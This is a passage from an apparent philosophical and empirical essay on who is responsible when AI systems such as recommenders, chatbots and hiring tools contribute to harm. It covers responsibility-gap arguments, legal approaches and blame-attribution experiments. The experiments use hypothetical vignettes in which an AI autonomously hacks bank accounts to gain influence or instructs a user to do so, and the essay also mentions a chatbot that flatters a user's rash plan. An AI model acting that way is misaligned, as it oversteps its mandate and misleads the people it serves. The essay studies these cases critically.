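Sparrow says it would be fair to blame the aircraft's programmers if their negligence led to the bombing, and Matthias likewise grants that an elevator company might be responsible for selling elevators without properly advertising their dangers. One reason Sparrow gives why the programmers need not have been negligent is that they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case those who sent it into battle took on the responsibility. The hiring tool's vendor could make a similar defense if it had told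 employers plainly how the ranking goes wrong. The video company can't, because its recommender goes straight to viewers, and nobody explained the ranking to the student.

Sparrow's other reason is that an autonomous system can make choices its programmers didn't predict. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The comparison doesn't suit a recommender, because the company runs it on its own servers, monitors its results and can retrain it or switch it off. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering update after three days. Although developers have little control over any single recommendation or reply, they have a great deal of control over whether the system keeps producing them.

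How much blame the company deserves depends on what its managers knew. If they had seen the survey and kept autoplay because it earned money, they accepted the harm. If they never asked how many viewers stayed longer than they wanted to, they may have been negligent, since a company that measures watch time could easily have run a survey. In either case, they didn't intend anyone to lose sleep.

A company that knew about the harm might appeal to the doctrine of double effect. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe it as the claim that causing harm is sometimes permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Defenders usually add that the good must be important enough to justify the harm. The pleasure other viewers get from autoplay might count, but the company would have to show that it could not have given them that pleasure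 with less harm, for instance by switching autoplay off after midnight.

The premise about developers is more convincing when an influence is new. Suppose a writing assistant picks up a political slant from its training text before anyone has found that such assistants can change people's opinions. Its developers had no particular reason to look for the slant, so its first effects on users may be nobody's fault. But developers can't plead ignorance indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises the related question of how long developers remain accountable for the bad effects of their products. Jakesch and colleagues published their experiment with opinionated writing assistants in 2023, so a developer who still hasn't tested for slant has a much weaker excuse.

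### Whether the system can be responsible

Sparrow thinks a machine can't be morally responsible because responsibility requires being a fitting target of punishment, and punishment has to make its target suffer. The suffering must also matter to us. If we punished a machine for dropping a bomb and then found that another machine had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first. Nobody would feel that they had wronged a recommender system by deleting it. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that algorithms lack sentience and so can't have the understanding that moral agents need.

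Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to separate morality from responsibility. They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer considers. In their view, a moral agent does not need free will or mental states. An observer sets a threshold on some measurable feature of a system's behaviour, and the system counts as good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

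If the threshold allowed at most 1% of late-night viewers to stay two hours longer than they meant to, the recommender would count as evil, because its figure is 3%. Floridi and Sanders hold such agents accountable but not responsible. They use "accountable" to mean that we can identify an agent as the source of a harm and respond, for example by modifying or deleting the agent. This sense is weaker than the one defined at the start, because a recommender can't give its viewers an explanation, and its company would have to correct it.

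The philosopher Deborah Johnson thinks computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Ethics covers them, unlike rocks and rivers, because people create and deploy them for a purpose. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the system and the user all contribute to the action. In the hiring case, these contributions would be the vendor's choice of scoring method, the ranking and the manager's decision to stop reading at ten. Johnson worries that calling the system a moral agent hides its connection to the people who design and use it.

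*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a more technical reply to Floridi and Sanders. It compares how a system looks to its user with how it looks to its designer, who can see the table of rules that controls it. A user may think a program is making choices when it is following a table it can't change. In that case, the designer bears full responsibility for what the program does. This doesn't directly settle the case of a recommender whose rules change as it retrains on new data, though the company decided that it should retrain and on what data.

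Both sides agree that people should not blame a recommender the way they would blame a person. They disagree largely about which description is more useful. An engineer looking for the component that keeps people awake can use Floridi and Sanders's vocabulary without a theory of mind, but a parent who wants to know who approved that component needs Johnson's. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) recently assessed Floridi and Sanders's proposal.

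Chai and Railton suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does corporations, even if the agents don't have minds like ours. Governments fine corporations, break them up and withdraw their licences, although corporations have no unified psyche or moral emotions. For this to work with an AI agent, the agent must be able to gain or lose something. A recommender owns nothing, so its company would pay any fine, and the company could have been fined directly. The proposal therefore suits future agents with their own assets better than it suits the systems in the three cases.

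### Whether the person's choice breaks the chain

The company's most obvious defence is that the student chose to keep watching. The best-known theory behind such defences comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who held that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain leading back to the first. Suppose a man throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If a breeze spreads the flames and a forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it.

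The man who resigned comes closest to meeting these conditions. He sent the letter deliberately and knew that he had no savings. The manager chose deliberately too, but she may have known little about how the tool produced its scores. The student's case is the least clear. Autoplay started each new clip unless she stopped it, so she may have stayed up until three without ever deciding to.

Someone who influences a choice can bear some responsibility for it even when the choice is fully voluntary. Hart and Honoré also discuss cases where one person gives another a reason to act, such as a financial adviser who persuades a client to buy worthless shares. The client buys them freely, but the adviser is still connected to the loss if the client acted partly on what the adviser told him and made up his mind only after hearing it. The second condition matters for the man with the letter. If he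 had already decided to resign, the chatbot's praise didn't induce him to do it. But if he was announcing a decision to see how it sounded, the praise may have settled the matter.

Someone can also be connected to a harm by giving another person the opportunity to do it. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open shares responsibility for a burglary, even though the burglar acts freely, because the door should be locked to keep burglars out. Whether the video company is like the house-sitter depends on whether it had a duty to protect late-night viewers from their own tiredness. A theory of causation can't determine whether it had that duty, so the student's free choice doesn't settle whether the company is responsible.

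John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control Matthias cites, judge responsibility by how a person came to act, not by whether she could have done otherwise. As Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues explain, they require only "guidance control", which is control over the mechanism that steers her behaviour. The mechanism must be her own and must respond to reasons. Roughly, this means that it lets her recognise a sensible range of reasons for acting differently, and that she would act on such a reason in at least some circumstances.

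Suppose the student had received a message at one in the morning saying that her exam would start two hours early. If she would have closed the app, then she was responding to reasons to some extent and is at least partly responsible for staying up. Most people who watch too many videos would pass this test. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues conclude that people are not morally responsible for what they do under an influence they cannot resist. That could excuse someone with a severe compulsion, but few people stay up late because of one.

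The student may have a better excuse under the requirement that the mechanism be her own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own partly by seeing themselves as the source of the actions it leads to, and as fair targets of other people's reactions to those actions. Her weakness for cliffhangers is her own if she has always liked them and knows it, but this is less clear if the recommender built up the habit over several months without her noticing. Judging her responsibility therefore requires looking at how she developed the habit, as well as what happened the night before the exam.

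Not knowing about an influence is also a doubtful excuse. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish hiding an intention to influence from hiding the means. A viewer may know that an app is meant to increase the time she spends on it but not know which clips it uses to do so. She has been only partly warned, like a customer who knows that a salesman works on commission but doesn't recognise his techniques.

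Not knowing about the influence is also different from not knowing about the consequences. Matthias says a responsible agent must know "the particular facts surrounding his action". The student knew about her exam and could see the time, unless the app covered the clock. The man knew he had no money. Neither needed to understand machine learning to see what might go wrong. The manager's ignorance is more serious, because if the ranking was faulty, she was turning away good applicants without knowing it. But she could have asked the vendor how the scores worked, or read ten applications lower on the list.

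A person who knows about an influence may still be unable to correct for it. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people did not prevent their attitudes from shifting. Being unable to correct for an influence is a better excuse than not knowing about it, so the fourth premise should depend on whether the person could correct for the influence rather than whether they knew about it.

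### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

Many people assume that the more a system decides for itself, the less responsibility anyone else has for what it does. Sparrow comes close to this view, arguing that if an agent acts autonomously, we can't hold anyone else responsible for its actions.

More than one person can be fully responsible for the same outcome. If a woman pays a man to kill her husband, the killer acts on his own decision, but both of them are fully responsible for the death. If two lifeguards fall asleep and a swimmer drowns whom either could have saved, neither can claim to be only half to blame. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern's degrees of causal responsibility need not add up to 1.

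Blame has no fixed total to be divided among the people at fault. The idea that it does probably comes from money. If a bad decision costs someone £10,000, the people at fault need to repay it only once, so whatever one of them pays reduces what the others owe.

Sparrow might answer that his real concern is control, and he has an example that doesn't depend on a fixed sum. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't control them but understand too little to be blamed for killing. Sparrow thinks no one is responsible when these children kill civilians. He expects intelligent weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

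The example can support the opposite conclusion. Most people would blame a commander who gave rifles to ten-year-olds more than one who armed adults, because children can't judge when to shoot. If so, people bear more responsibility for what they send out when it has limited agency. A company that lets a recommender choose clips for exhausted viewers, knowing that it doesn't understand exhaustion, would be more to blame than one that employed a human editor to choose them.

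Agency isn't needed to make an outcome unpredictable. Dice have no agency, but a man who rolls them to decide where to point a loaded gun can't foresee whom he will hit. Nobody thinks this creates a responsibility gap. His responsibility depends on whether he should have fired the gun, just as responsibility for a system whose individual choices nobody can predict depends on whether it should have been deployed. A system's agency may explain why its behaviour is hard to foresee, but it gives no separate reason to blame people less.

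### Systems under human supervision

Sven Nyholm accepts that some machines have a kind of agency but argues that people remain responsible. Writing in 2018 about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, he observed that these machines pursue goals in a limited area, under human supervision and authority. He thinks we should regard them as junior partners in a collaboration, with humans as the managers. To find out who is responsible, he would ask whose goals the machine serves, who monitors its performance, and who can stop it or change how it works.

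With a self-driving car, the passenger chooses the destination, while the manufacturer may collect data from the car and update its software. Responsibility for the recommender seems to lie more clearly with the company, which set the goal, sees the figures and updates it, while the student can only stop it. In the man's case, responsibility seems divided, because he asked for the letter and decided to send it, but the company trained the chatbot that praised him.

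Karpova (2025) cites Nyholm on delegation in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility* and says that people may delegate a task only if they keep control, oversight and accountability. She thinks learning systems weaken all three. Nyholm's managers could reply that human employees also surprise their supervisors, and that supervision never required predicting everything. But they do need to monitor the right things. If the video company monitors only watch time, its staff could supervise the recommender diligently for years without learning that it makes people lose sleep.

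The hiring manager is supposed to supervise the tool, but the tool, unlike a car, shapes the judgement she would use to do it. If she reads the top ten applications and finds ten good candidates, she will conclude that the ranking works, without having seen anyone it placed lower. To supervise the tool properly, she would need evidence that it didn't select, such as a random sample from all 200 applications. Her employer is better placed than she is to arrange this, and is responsible for not having done so.

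### Replies that deny or divide the gap

Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. He argues that they do have the relevant kind of control, and he defends the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the chain of command, which he thinks already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what such weapons do.

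These replies are more convincing for armies, where officers know in advance who commands whom, than for technology companies. At the video company, one team may choose the recommender's target, another may design autoplay, and a third may study viewers' well-being without any power over the other two. Each team could say that another team was responsible for viewers staying up late. That is a reason to criticise the executives who organised the company this way, so responsibility doesn't disappear, but an outsider may find it hard to trace.

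Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone should agree beforehand to answer for whatever a machine does, in exchange for a prestigious office. This person would need no other causal link to the harm. A video company could appoint an executive on these terms. The agreement would meet Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to punish people for what they couldn't control, since the executive would have volunteered. However, the executive may have done nothing wrong, so a victim who wants an apology from the person at fault might not be satisfied.

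Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He points out that we hold people responsible in several ways, such as judging what an action reveals about them, asking for their reasons, and imposing consequences. He thinks these practices are flexible enough that at least one will usually apply. If the student can't show that any engineer acted badly, she can still ask the company to explain why autoplay is on by default. Tigard is probably right that we can nearly always demand something of someone. But people who believe in the gap are mostly talking about blame, which may be missing even when other forms of responsibility remain.

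Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci make this disagreement easier to manage by dividing the gap into four:

- A culpability gap exists if nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- A moral accountability gap exists if people can't explain their own decisions because a system played too large or too obscure a part in them. The manager has this problem if a rejected applicant asks her why he wasn't good enough.
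- A public accountability gap exists if citizens can't get an explanation from officials. The hiring tool would create one if the employer were a city council that couldn't say how it chose its staff.
- An active responsibility gap exists if the people who design or use a system aren't sufficiently aware of their duties, or able and motivated to carry them out. The video company has such a gap if preventing lost sleep is nobody's job.

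The gaps can occur separately. In the hiring case, it may be easy to find someone to blame because the employer never tested the tool, but still impossible to explain the rejection to the applicant. The gaps also need different remedies, since punishing an executive would not help the applicant, but a clear explanation of the score would, even if nobody was at fault.

Karpova proposes distributing responsibility among designers, the organisations that deploy a system, its users and regulators, according to what each can foresee and change. She wants to avoid scapegoating the people who happen to be using a system when it fails. She also includes algorithms as "mediating agents", although she denies that they are full moral agents. It is hard to see what responsibility this gives them, as they can neither take blame nor pay compensation. Her distinction between finding who was liable for a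 past harm and deciding who should prevent the next one is more useful. For example, the student's university might be well placed to warn other students about late-night viewing, although it did nothing to cause her late night.

### Verdicts on the three cases

The table lists the verdict each view most naturally supports. Hart and Honoré's theory is mainly about causal responsibility, and Fischer and Ravizza's applies only to the person who made the choice.

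| View | The student's lost sleep | The man's resignation | The 190 unread applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap argument, with Sparrow's exception for negligence | No one, unless the company was negligent | No one, unless the company was negligent | No one, unless the vendor, employer or manager was negligent |
| Floridi and Sanders | The recommender is accountable, but not responsible | The chatbot is accountable, but not responsible | The tool is accountable, but not responsible |
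| Johnson | The company and the student, acting through the app | The company and the man, acting through the chatbot | The vendor and the manager, acting through the tool |
| Hart and Honoré | Unclear, because she never chose most of the clips | The man, if he had already decided | The manager, and the vendor if its scores gave her a reason |
| Fischer and Ravizza | The student, if a good reason would have stopped her and the habit is her own | The man | The manager |
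| Nyholm | Mainly the company | The man for sending the letter, the company for the chatbot's tendency to praise | The employer and the manager, with the vendor |

The verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Someone can accept both Fischer and Ravizza's view that the student is responsible for staying up and Nyholm's view that the company is responsible for the recommender, because one party's responsibility need not reduce the other's. The gap argument does conflict with the other views, and that disagreement depends mostly on how much care developers owe to people they can't identify beforehand. The gap is large if developers must only avoid harms they can predict one at a time, but little of it remains in the student's case if they must also look for common harms and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

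The man's case is the hardest. Suppose the company tested the chatbot carefully, found no sign that it encouraged rash decisions, and corrected the problem as soon as users reported it. Then perhaps nobody at the company is to blame for the praise. The man would still be responsible for resigning, but he could reasonably complain that he asked for advice and received encouragement that nobody had thought about. The company could owe him an explanation, and perhaps some help, even if it was not at fault.

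Unlike the student and the man, the applicants made no choice that anyone could hold against them. They didn't know about the tool, couldn't resist it and gained nothing from it. The manager can't use her lack of understanding as an excuse, as the student might, because she was using the tool on other people. If she suspected that the score was unreliable, she had a duty to the applicants to read further. If her employer gave her an hour to deal with 200 applications, much of the blame belongs to whoever set that limit.

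## How people assign causation and blame to AI systems

Jurors, customers and voters also judge who is responsible when an AI system contributes to a harm, most of them without a philosophical theory. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the United Kingdom and the United States to make such judgements about a fictional crime. They point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, as Hart and Honoré observed. The way people ordinarily pick out causes can therefore affect who is held liable.

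### A bank hack with three levels of AI agency

In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how far each could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. The first 50 participants rated the AI as more of a cause than Brown (80.4 versus 42.2) and as more blameworthy (78.4 versus 45).

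A second study varied the AI's agency. In the low version, Brown tells the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank, so he sets both the goal and the means. In the medium version, he sets only the goal. In the high version, he tells the AI only that he wants money for a political campaign. The AI concludes that wealth would increase its own influence, so it hacks the bank. Carro and Lagnado say they recruited 159 people, but the groups they report (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162.

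| AI's agency | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants treated the AI as the main cause once it had chosen the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, which is odd because Brown asked for nothing in that version. Participants still blamed him as much as when he gave the order to make money. Some may have thought it reckless to confide in such a system, or may have used the middle of the scale because they found him hard to judge.

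Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference between the low and medium versions to autonomy, the one part of agency they set out to vary. But Brown's conduct changed too. In the low version, the story describes him as "malicious" and he orders a crime, while in the medium version he makes an innocent request. That alone could explain why his blame fell by 37 points. The rise in the AI's ratings is better evidence for an effect of autonomy, because the AI carried out the same hack in both versions.

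In the low version, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without Brown as without the AI, yet they rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause. Their causal ratings therefore depended on more than how much difference each had made. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever acted knowingly, on purpose and free from outside control. In earlier research in which one human instructed another, people generally saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. Participants may have assumed that the AI, unlike a human, could not refuse an order.

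### When the AI instructs and the human acts

The third study most resembles the cases of the student, the man with the resignation letter and the manager, because the AI's influence passes through a person's decision. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in the low and medium stories. In one version, the AI tells Brown to make money by breaking into the bank, and he finds the security flaws and transfers the money himself. In the other, the AI tells him only to make money quickly, and hacking is his own idea. The table compares the new ratings with those from the second study, rounded to whole numbers.

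| Instruction | Who instructs whom | Instructor: cause | Instructor: blame | Hacker: cause | Hacker: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Brown instructs the AI | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | The AI instructs Brown | 56 | 57 | 84 | 87 |
| Make money | Brown instructs the AI | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| Make money | The AI instructs Brown | 27 | 26 | 93 | 94 |

When the instruction was to hack the bank, participants held Brown mainly responsible, whether he gave the instruction or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they held the hacker mainly responsible, whether that was Brown or the AI. Even when Brown freely chose to follow the AI's instruction to commit the crime, participants rated the AI above the midpoint of the scale for both causation and blame.

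The most informative ratings are for the two instructors who asked only for money, Brown and the AI. Participants rated the chance that the losses would have happened without the instruction at 41 out of 100 for Brown and 46 for the AI, which is not a significant difference. Yet they rated Brown's instruction at 51 as a cause and the AI's at 27. They seem to have seen the AI as less of a cause even though they thought its instruction made about as much difference to the outcome. People judging a real case might similarly underrate a chatbot's part in a decision because they think of the human as the one who really acts.

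This comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately. Participants in the role-swapped study were about seven years older on average. Randomly assigning people across all four stories would remove that problem.

Unlike in the three cases, the AI's influence in both role-swapped versions is intended, because it wants money to launch its own political campaign. Only the version in which it tells Brown to hack the bank describes it as "rogue", so that word may explain part of the gap between 57 and 26 for blame.

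It is unclear how participants would have rated the chatbot that praised the man's plan to resign. If they care most about intention, they would probably blame it less than Brown's scheming AI. But the chatbot endorsed exactly what the man went on to do, whereas the vague instruction to make money left the crime to Brown. A useful experiment would keep the endorsement the same and tell one group that the chatbot wanted the man to resign, another that training on ratings had produced the praise, and a third nothing about why the chatbot praised the plan.

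### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

In the fourth study, participants also rated the AI's developer. In the low-agency story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants rated Brown's causal role at 85.7, the developer's at 77.9 and the AI's at 54.3. In the medium-agency story, the developer had neglected tests that might have revealed the danger, and Brown was out buying groceries while the AI worked.

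The fifth study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a component that carried it out. The table gives the causal ratings from every story in which Brown asked only for money and the AI chose the means.

| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 42.2 | 80.4 | Not in the story |
| Brown also explains his campaign in court | 50.9 | 79.5 | Not in the story |
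| A developer has skipped safety tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| The AI has two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 for the language model, 78.4 for the acting component | Not in the story |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced what people attributed to Brown but not what they attributed to the AI. The evidence for this difference is weak. Brown's rating fell by 13 points and the AI's by 6, and only Brown's fall was significant when each was tested separately. When Carro and Lagnado compared the two falls directly, they found no significant difference for causation, blame or foreseeability.

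They also compared the developer story with the one in which Brown explains his campaign, although the developer story doesn't mention a campaign. The basic story is a better comparison because it doesn't mention one either. Brown's rating was only 4 points lower in the developer story than in the basic one. The evidence that people hold the developer responsible is much stronger. People rated the developer about as high as the AI for causation and higher for blame (82.2 to 68.5), although the AI had carried out the hack.

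Splitting the AI had a larger effect on Brown. His rating was 17 points lower than in the basic story and 26 points lower than in the campaign story, although his request was the same. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so adding another party to the story did not require them to lower his score, but they may have treated responsibility as a fixed sum. In the low-agency story, where he had ordered the crime, his rating hardly changed.

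Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but the second figure is for the language model alone. The component that carried out the hack scored 78.4, almost the same as the undivided AI and significantly higher than the language model, though the language model had worked out the steps. Of the two software components, participants held the one closer to the harm more responsible, as people usually do when judging two humans.

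### An assistant that only gives warnings

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an everyday case of AI advice. Their 746 participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. An AI assistant can warn the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but it can't steer or brake. The scenarios varied in whether the assistant was on and whether the cars crashed.

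Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant from −100 (complete disagreement that the party was responsible) to 100 (complete agreement). In the crash stories, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference to the ratings. Participants rated the assistant as sharing responsibility even though they described it as a tool.

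When the assistant was on, people did not clearly agree, on average, that it shared responsibility for the crash, but they disagreed less strongly than when it was off. With the assistant off, its rating was 143 points below the driver's. The driver's average could not exceed 100, so the assistant's was at most −43, and a rise of 47 points brings it to 4 at best.

The assistant received much more credit for avoiding a crash. In those stories, having it on raised its rating by 137 points, to about the driver's level. Longin and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people also give human advisers more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. Part of this difference may be reasonable. If a warning helps a driver stop in time, the assistant and the driver have both contributed to the result, whereas a driver who crashes despite a warning may have ignored it.

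A follow-up study with 194 participants replaced the AI with a warning device that did not use AI. Participants did not rate this device as more responsible when it was on, so the use of AI does seem to matter. It is less clear that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility, because the driver's rating also fell with the ordinary device, by 17 points compared with 28 for the AI. This smaller fall was not significant in the main statistical model, but the follow-up had only half as many participants as the main study had for its crash stories.

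If people judge hiring as they judge driving, they would blame a manager somewhat less for a bad appointment when an AI had recommended the candidate, even if they regarded the AI as a tool. But the pattern may not hold outside driving, and Carro and Lagnado describe the wider research as mixed. Some studies of autonomous vehicles found that people blamed the system more than the human, while a study set in farming found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

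### Changing the description

Journalists and companies can call the same system an algorithm, a computer program or AI. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested whether ten such terms affect how people perceive and evaluate the same kind of system, measuring perceived properties, fairness and trust. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) measured preferences and behaviour in two experiments and found that participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". Neither study shows whether a different name changes whom people blame, since someone may trust an "algorithm" more and still blame its maker when it fails.

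Longer descriptions of an AI affect how much responsibility people assign to it. In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, one group read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and another read about an AI artist with human traits. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), one group read about "Tony", an AI that could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar, while the other read about "the AI" or "the algorithm". Describing the AI as having a mind increased the blame it received. However, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among five parties, so every point added to Tony had to come from another party. The study therefore can't show whether people would have blamed the humans less if the total had not been fixed.

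These descriptions also change several things at once. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 954 people about trust in AI, distinguish four kinds of human-like description, which portray a system as a thinker, an agent, a living thing or a communicator. Tony seems to be described as at least a thinker and an agent, and his guitar also suggests a social life. An experiment that changed only the word "decide" might find a much smaller effect.

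Outside the laboratory, people sometimes describe very simple systems as agents. In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to help award A-level grades to school-leavers in England. *The algorithm will screw you* analysed tweets about the results and found that they most often presented the algorithm as active, as if it could make decisions independently. It concluded that this shifted blame to the algorithm, though people on Twitter also blamed Ofqual and the government. However, grammar is an uncertain guide to blame, because a student who writes that an algorithm ruined her future may be furious with the minister who approved it.

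### Whether talk of AI agency misleads

Some researchers want people to stop describing AI systems as agents. In *Language of algorithms*, Kajava and Sawhney (2023) report the philosopher John Searle's distinction between behaviour, which anyone can observe, and action, which requires an agent with a will. On this view, saying that a machine performs actions wrongly credits it with agency.

Other critics are more worried about the people such language leaves out. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. Someone who reads that "the algorithm rejected 190 applicants" may not ask who set the criteria or who gave the manager an hour to read the applications. Some writers go further and call AI agency a myth that hides human agency.

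Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, share these concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They dispute Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that designers control how their systems behave, because developers can train a system to reach a goal without specifying how, and the system may then do things nobody foresaw. They also argue that people who assume AI systems can't have agency will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency. Crook similarly argues that viewers overlook the agency of recommenders.

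Chan and colleagues consider an AI system more agentic when its operators specify less about how it should reach a goal, and when it affects the world more directly, behaves more as though it were pursuing a measurable objective, and plans further ahead. They do not mean that it is conscious or a moral agent. For example, a researcher who uses a search engine for a literature review still chooses and reads the papers, while a more agentic system takes a topic and finds the papers itself. This saves the researcher time, but the researcher no longer decides which papers are relevant.

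They also deny that recognising this kind of agency transfers responsibility to the system. An employer can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who goes on to harm a customer, even though the employee is clearly an agent. The comparison works well for a company that deploys a recommender without checking its effects. It doesn't address readers who hear only about the recommender. Everyone knows that an employee has an employer, but fewer people may think about who chose watch time as the recommender's target.

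The experiments partly support both sides. The studies of AI art and of Tony suggest that describing a system as an agent or as having a mind makes people hold it more responsible, as the critics fear. But Carro and Lagnado's participants gave high blame ratings to both the AI and its developer in the same story, so seeing a system as an agent doesn't prevent people from blaming the company behind it. Those participants had read that the developer skipped safety tests. In the first three studies, participants couldn't blame the developer because neither the stories nor the questions mentioned one. Leaving the company out of the story may hide it more than using an active verb for the AI does.

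Researchers could test the effect of calling an AI an agent directly by describing the same AI as an agent to half the participants and as a tool to the other half, and mentioning the developer to only half of each group. Participants would first list whoever they thought was responsible, then rate each party separately. If the agent description made people less likely to list the developer, even when the story mentioned one, critics of the word "agent" would have a strong case for changing it.

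Chan and colleagues' claim is about whether people notice a loss of control, so testing it requires a different kind of evidence. Carro and Lagnado suggest their participants may have held humans responsible because they assumed humans remain in control of AI, and they warn that this assumption may be false. Their explanation is consistent with Chan and colleagues' concern, but they did not measure how much control participants thought anyone had.

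A writer can describe both what the company did and what the system learned, as in "The company trained the recommender to increase watch time, and the recommender learned to favour cliffhangers." This wording identifies who chose the target without implying that they chose each clip.

### Why the ratings do not show who deserves blame

Researchers who write vignettes specify facts that people would dispute in a real case. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, so a high rating for the AI is unsurprising. In the student's case, someone would first have to find out whether the recommender favoured cliffhangers because they made it harder to stop, and what the company knew about it.

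The ratings also don't show what participants meant by "blame". A person can blame the brakes for a crash without thinking they did anything wrong. When participants gave Brown's AI 74 out of 100 for blame, some may have meant that it was defective, and others that it deserved condemnation. In the first study, 26% of their written explanations mentioned intention or foreseeability and 20% mentioned autonomy, which suggests that some did think of the AI as a wrongdoer. These explanations don't establish that the AI actually foresaw any harm.

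Even unanimous ratings would not establish that blame was fair. *Owning Decisions* notes that fair blame usually depends on knowledge and control. A survey can show whether people apply these conditions, but not whether a particular developer met them. People can also apply them inconsistently. Participants held Brown less responsible when the story divided the AI into two parts, though this changed nothing he knew or did. If that difference affected a verdict, a company or a user could make the user look less responsible just by describing the software in more detail.

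## Legal rules for influence that no one intended

In many areas of law, a judge will tell jurors that the claimant has to prove someone's state of mind, even though the jurors may instinctively blame a chatbot or a company. A person who sues for fraud generally has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Before cancelling a contract for undue influence, a court usually looks for someone who exploited the signer's trust. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, add that liability often depends on intention in free speech, copyright and criminal law.

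Legal rules that require a guilty mind would suit a colleague who deliberately talked a man into resigning. They are hard to apply to a chatbot that praised the man's plan, because the chatbot may have no beliefs about whether the plan is sensible, and nobody at the company that runs it read the conversation. If neither the chatbot nor the company had a guilty mind, companies could escape liability by replacing human advisers with software.

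Some legal rules don't require proof of intent. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Jake Moffatt relied on an Air Canada chatbot's incorrect advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal disagreed, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$812. He did not have to show that anyone meant to mislead him. But as Medsker and Virmani point out, his case was unusual because the loss was easy to identify and had a single cause.

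### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin propose that courts treat AI programs as risky agents, in the legal sense of "agent", that lack intentions. They think the people and companies behind a program should always be responsible for it. The law already has two ways of dealing with minds that a court can't inspect, and they would apply both to AI.

One legal approach to unintended influence is to ascribe an intention. Tort law treats people as intending an injury if they know that their act is substantially certain to cause it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

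The other approach is to disregard intentions and compare conduct with an outside standard, such as reasonable care. Where a law requires that a person acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. They would keep any standard that is already stricter than reasonable care. For example, a company whose software acts as a client's trusted financial adviser would owe the client the same high level of care as a human adviser.

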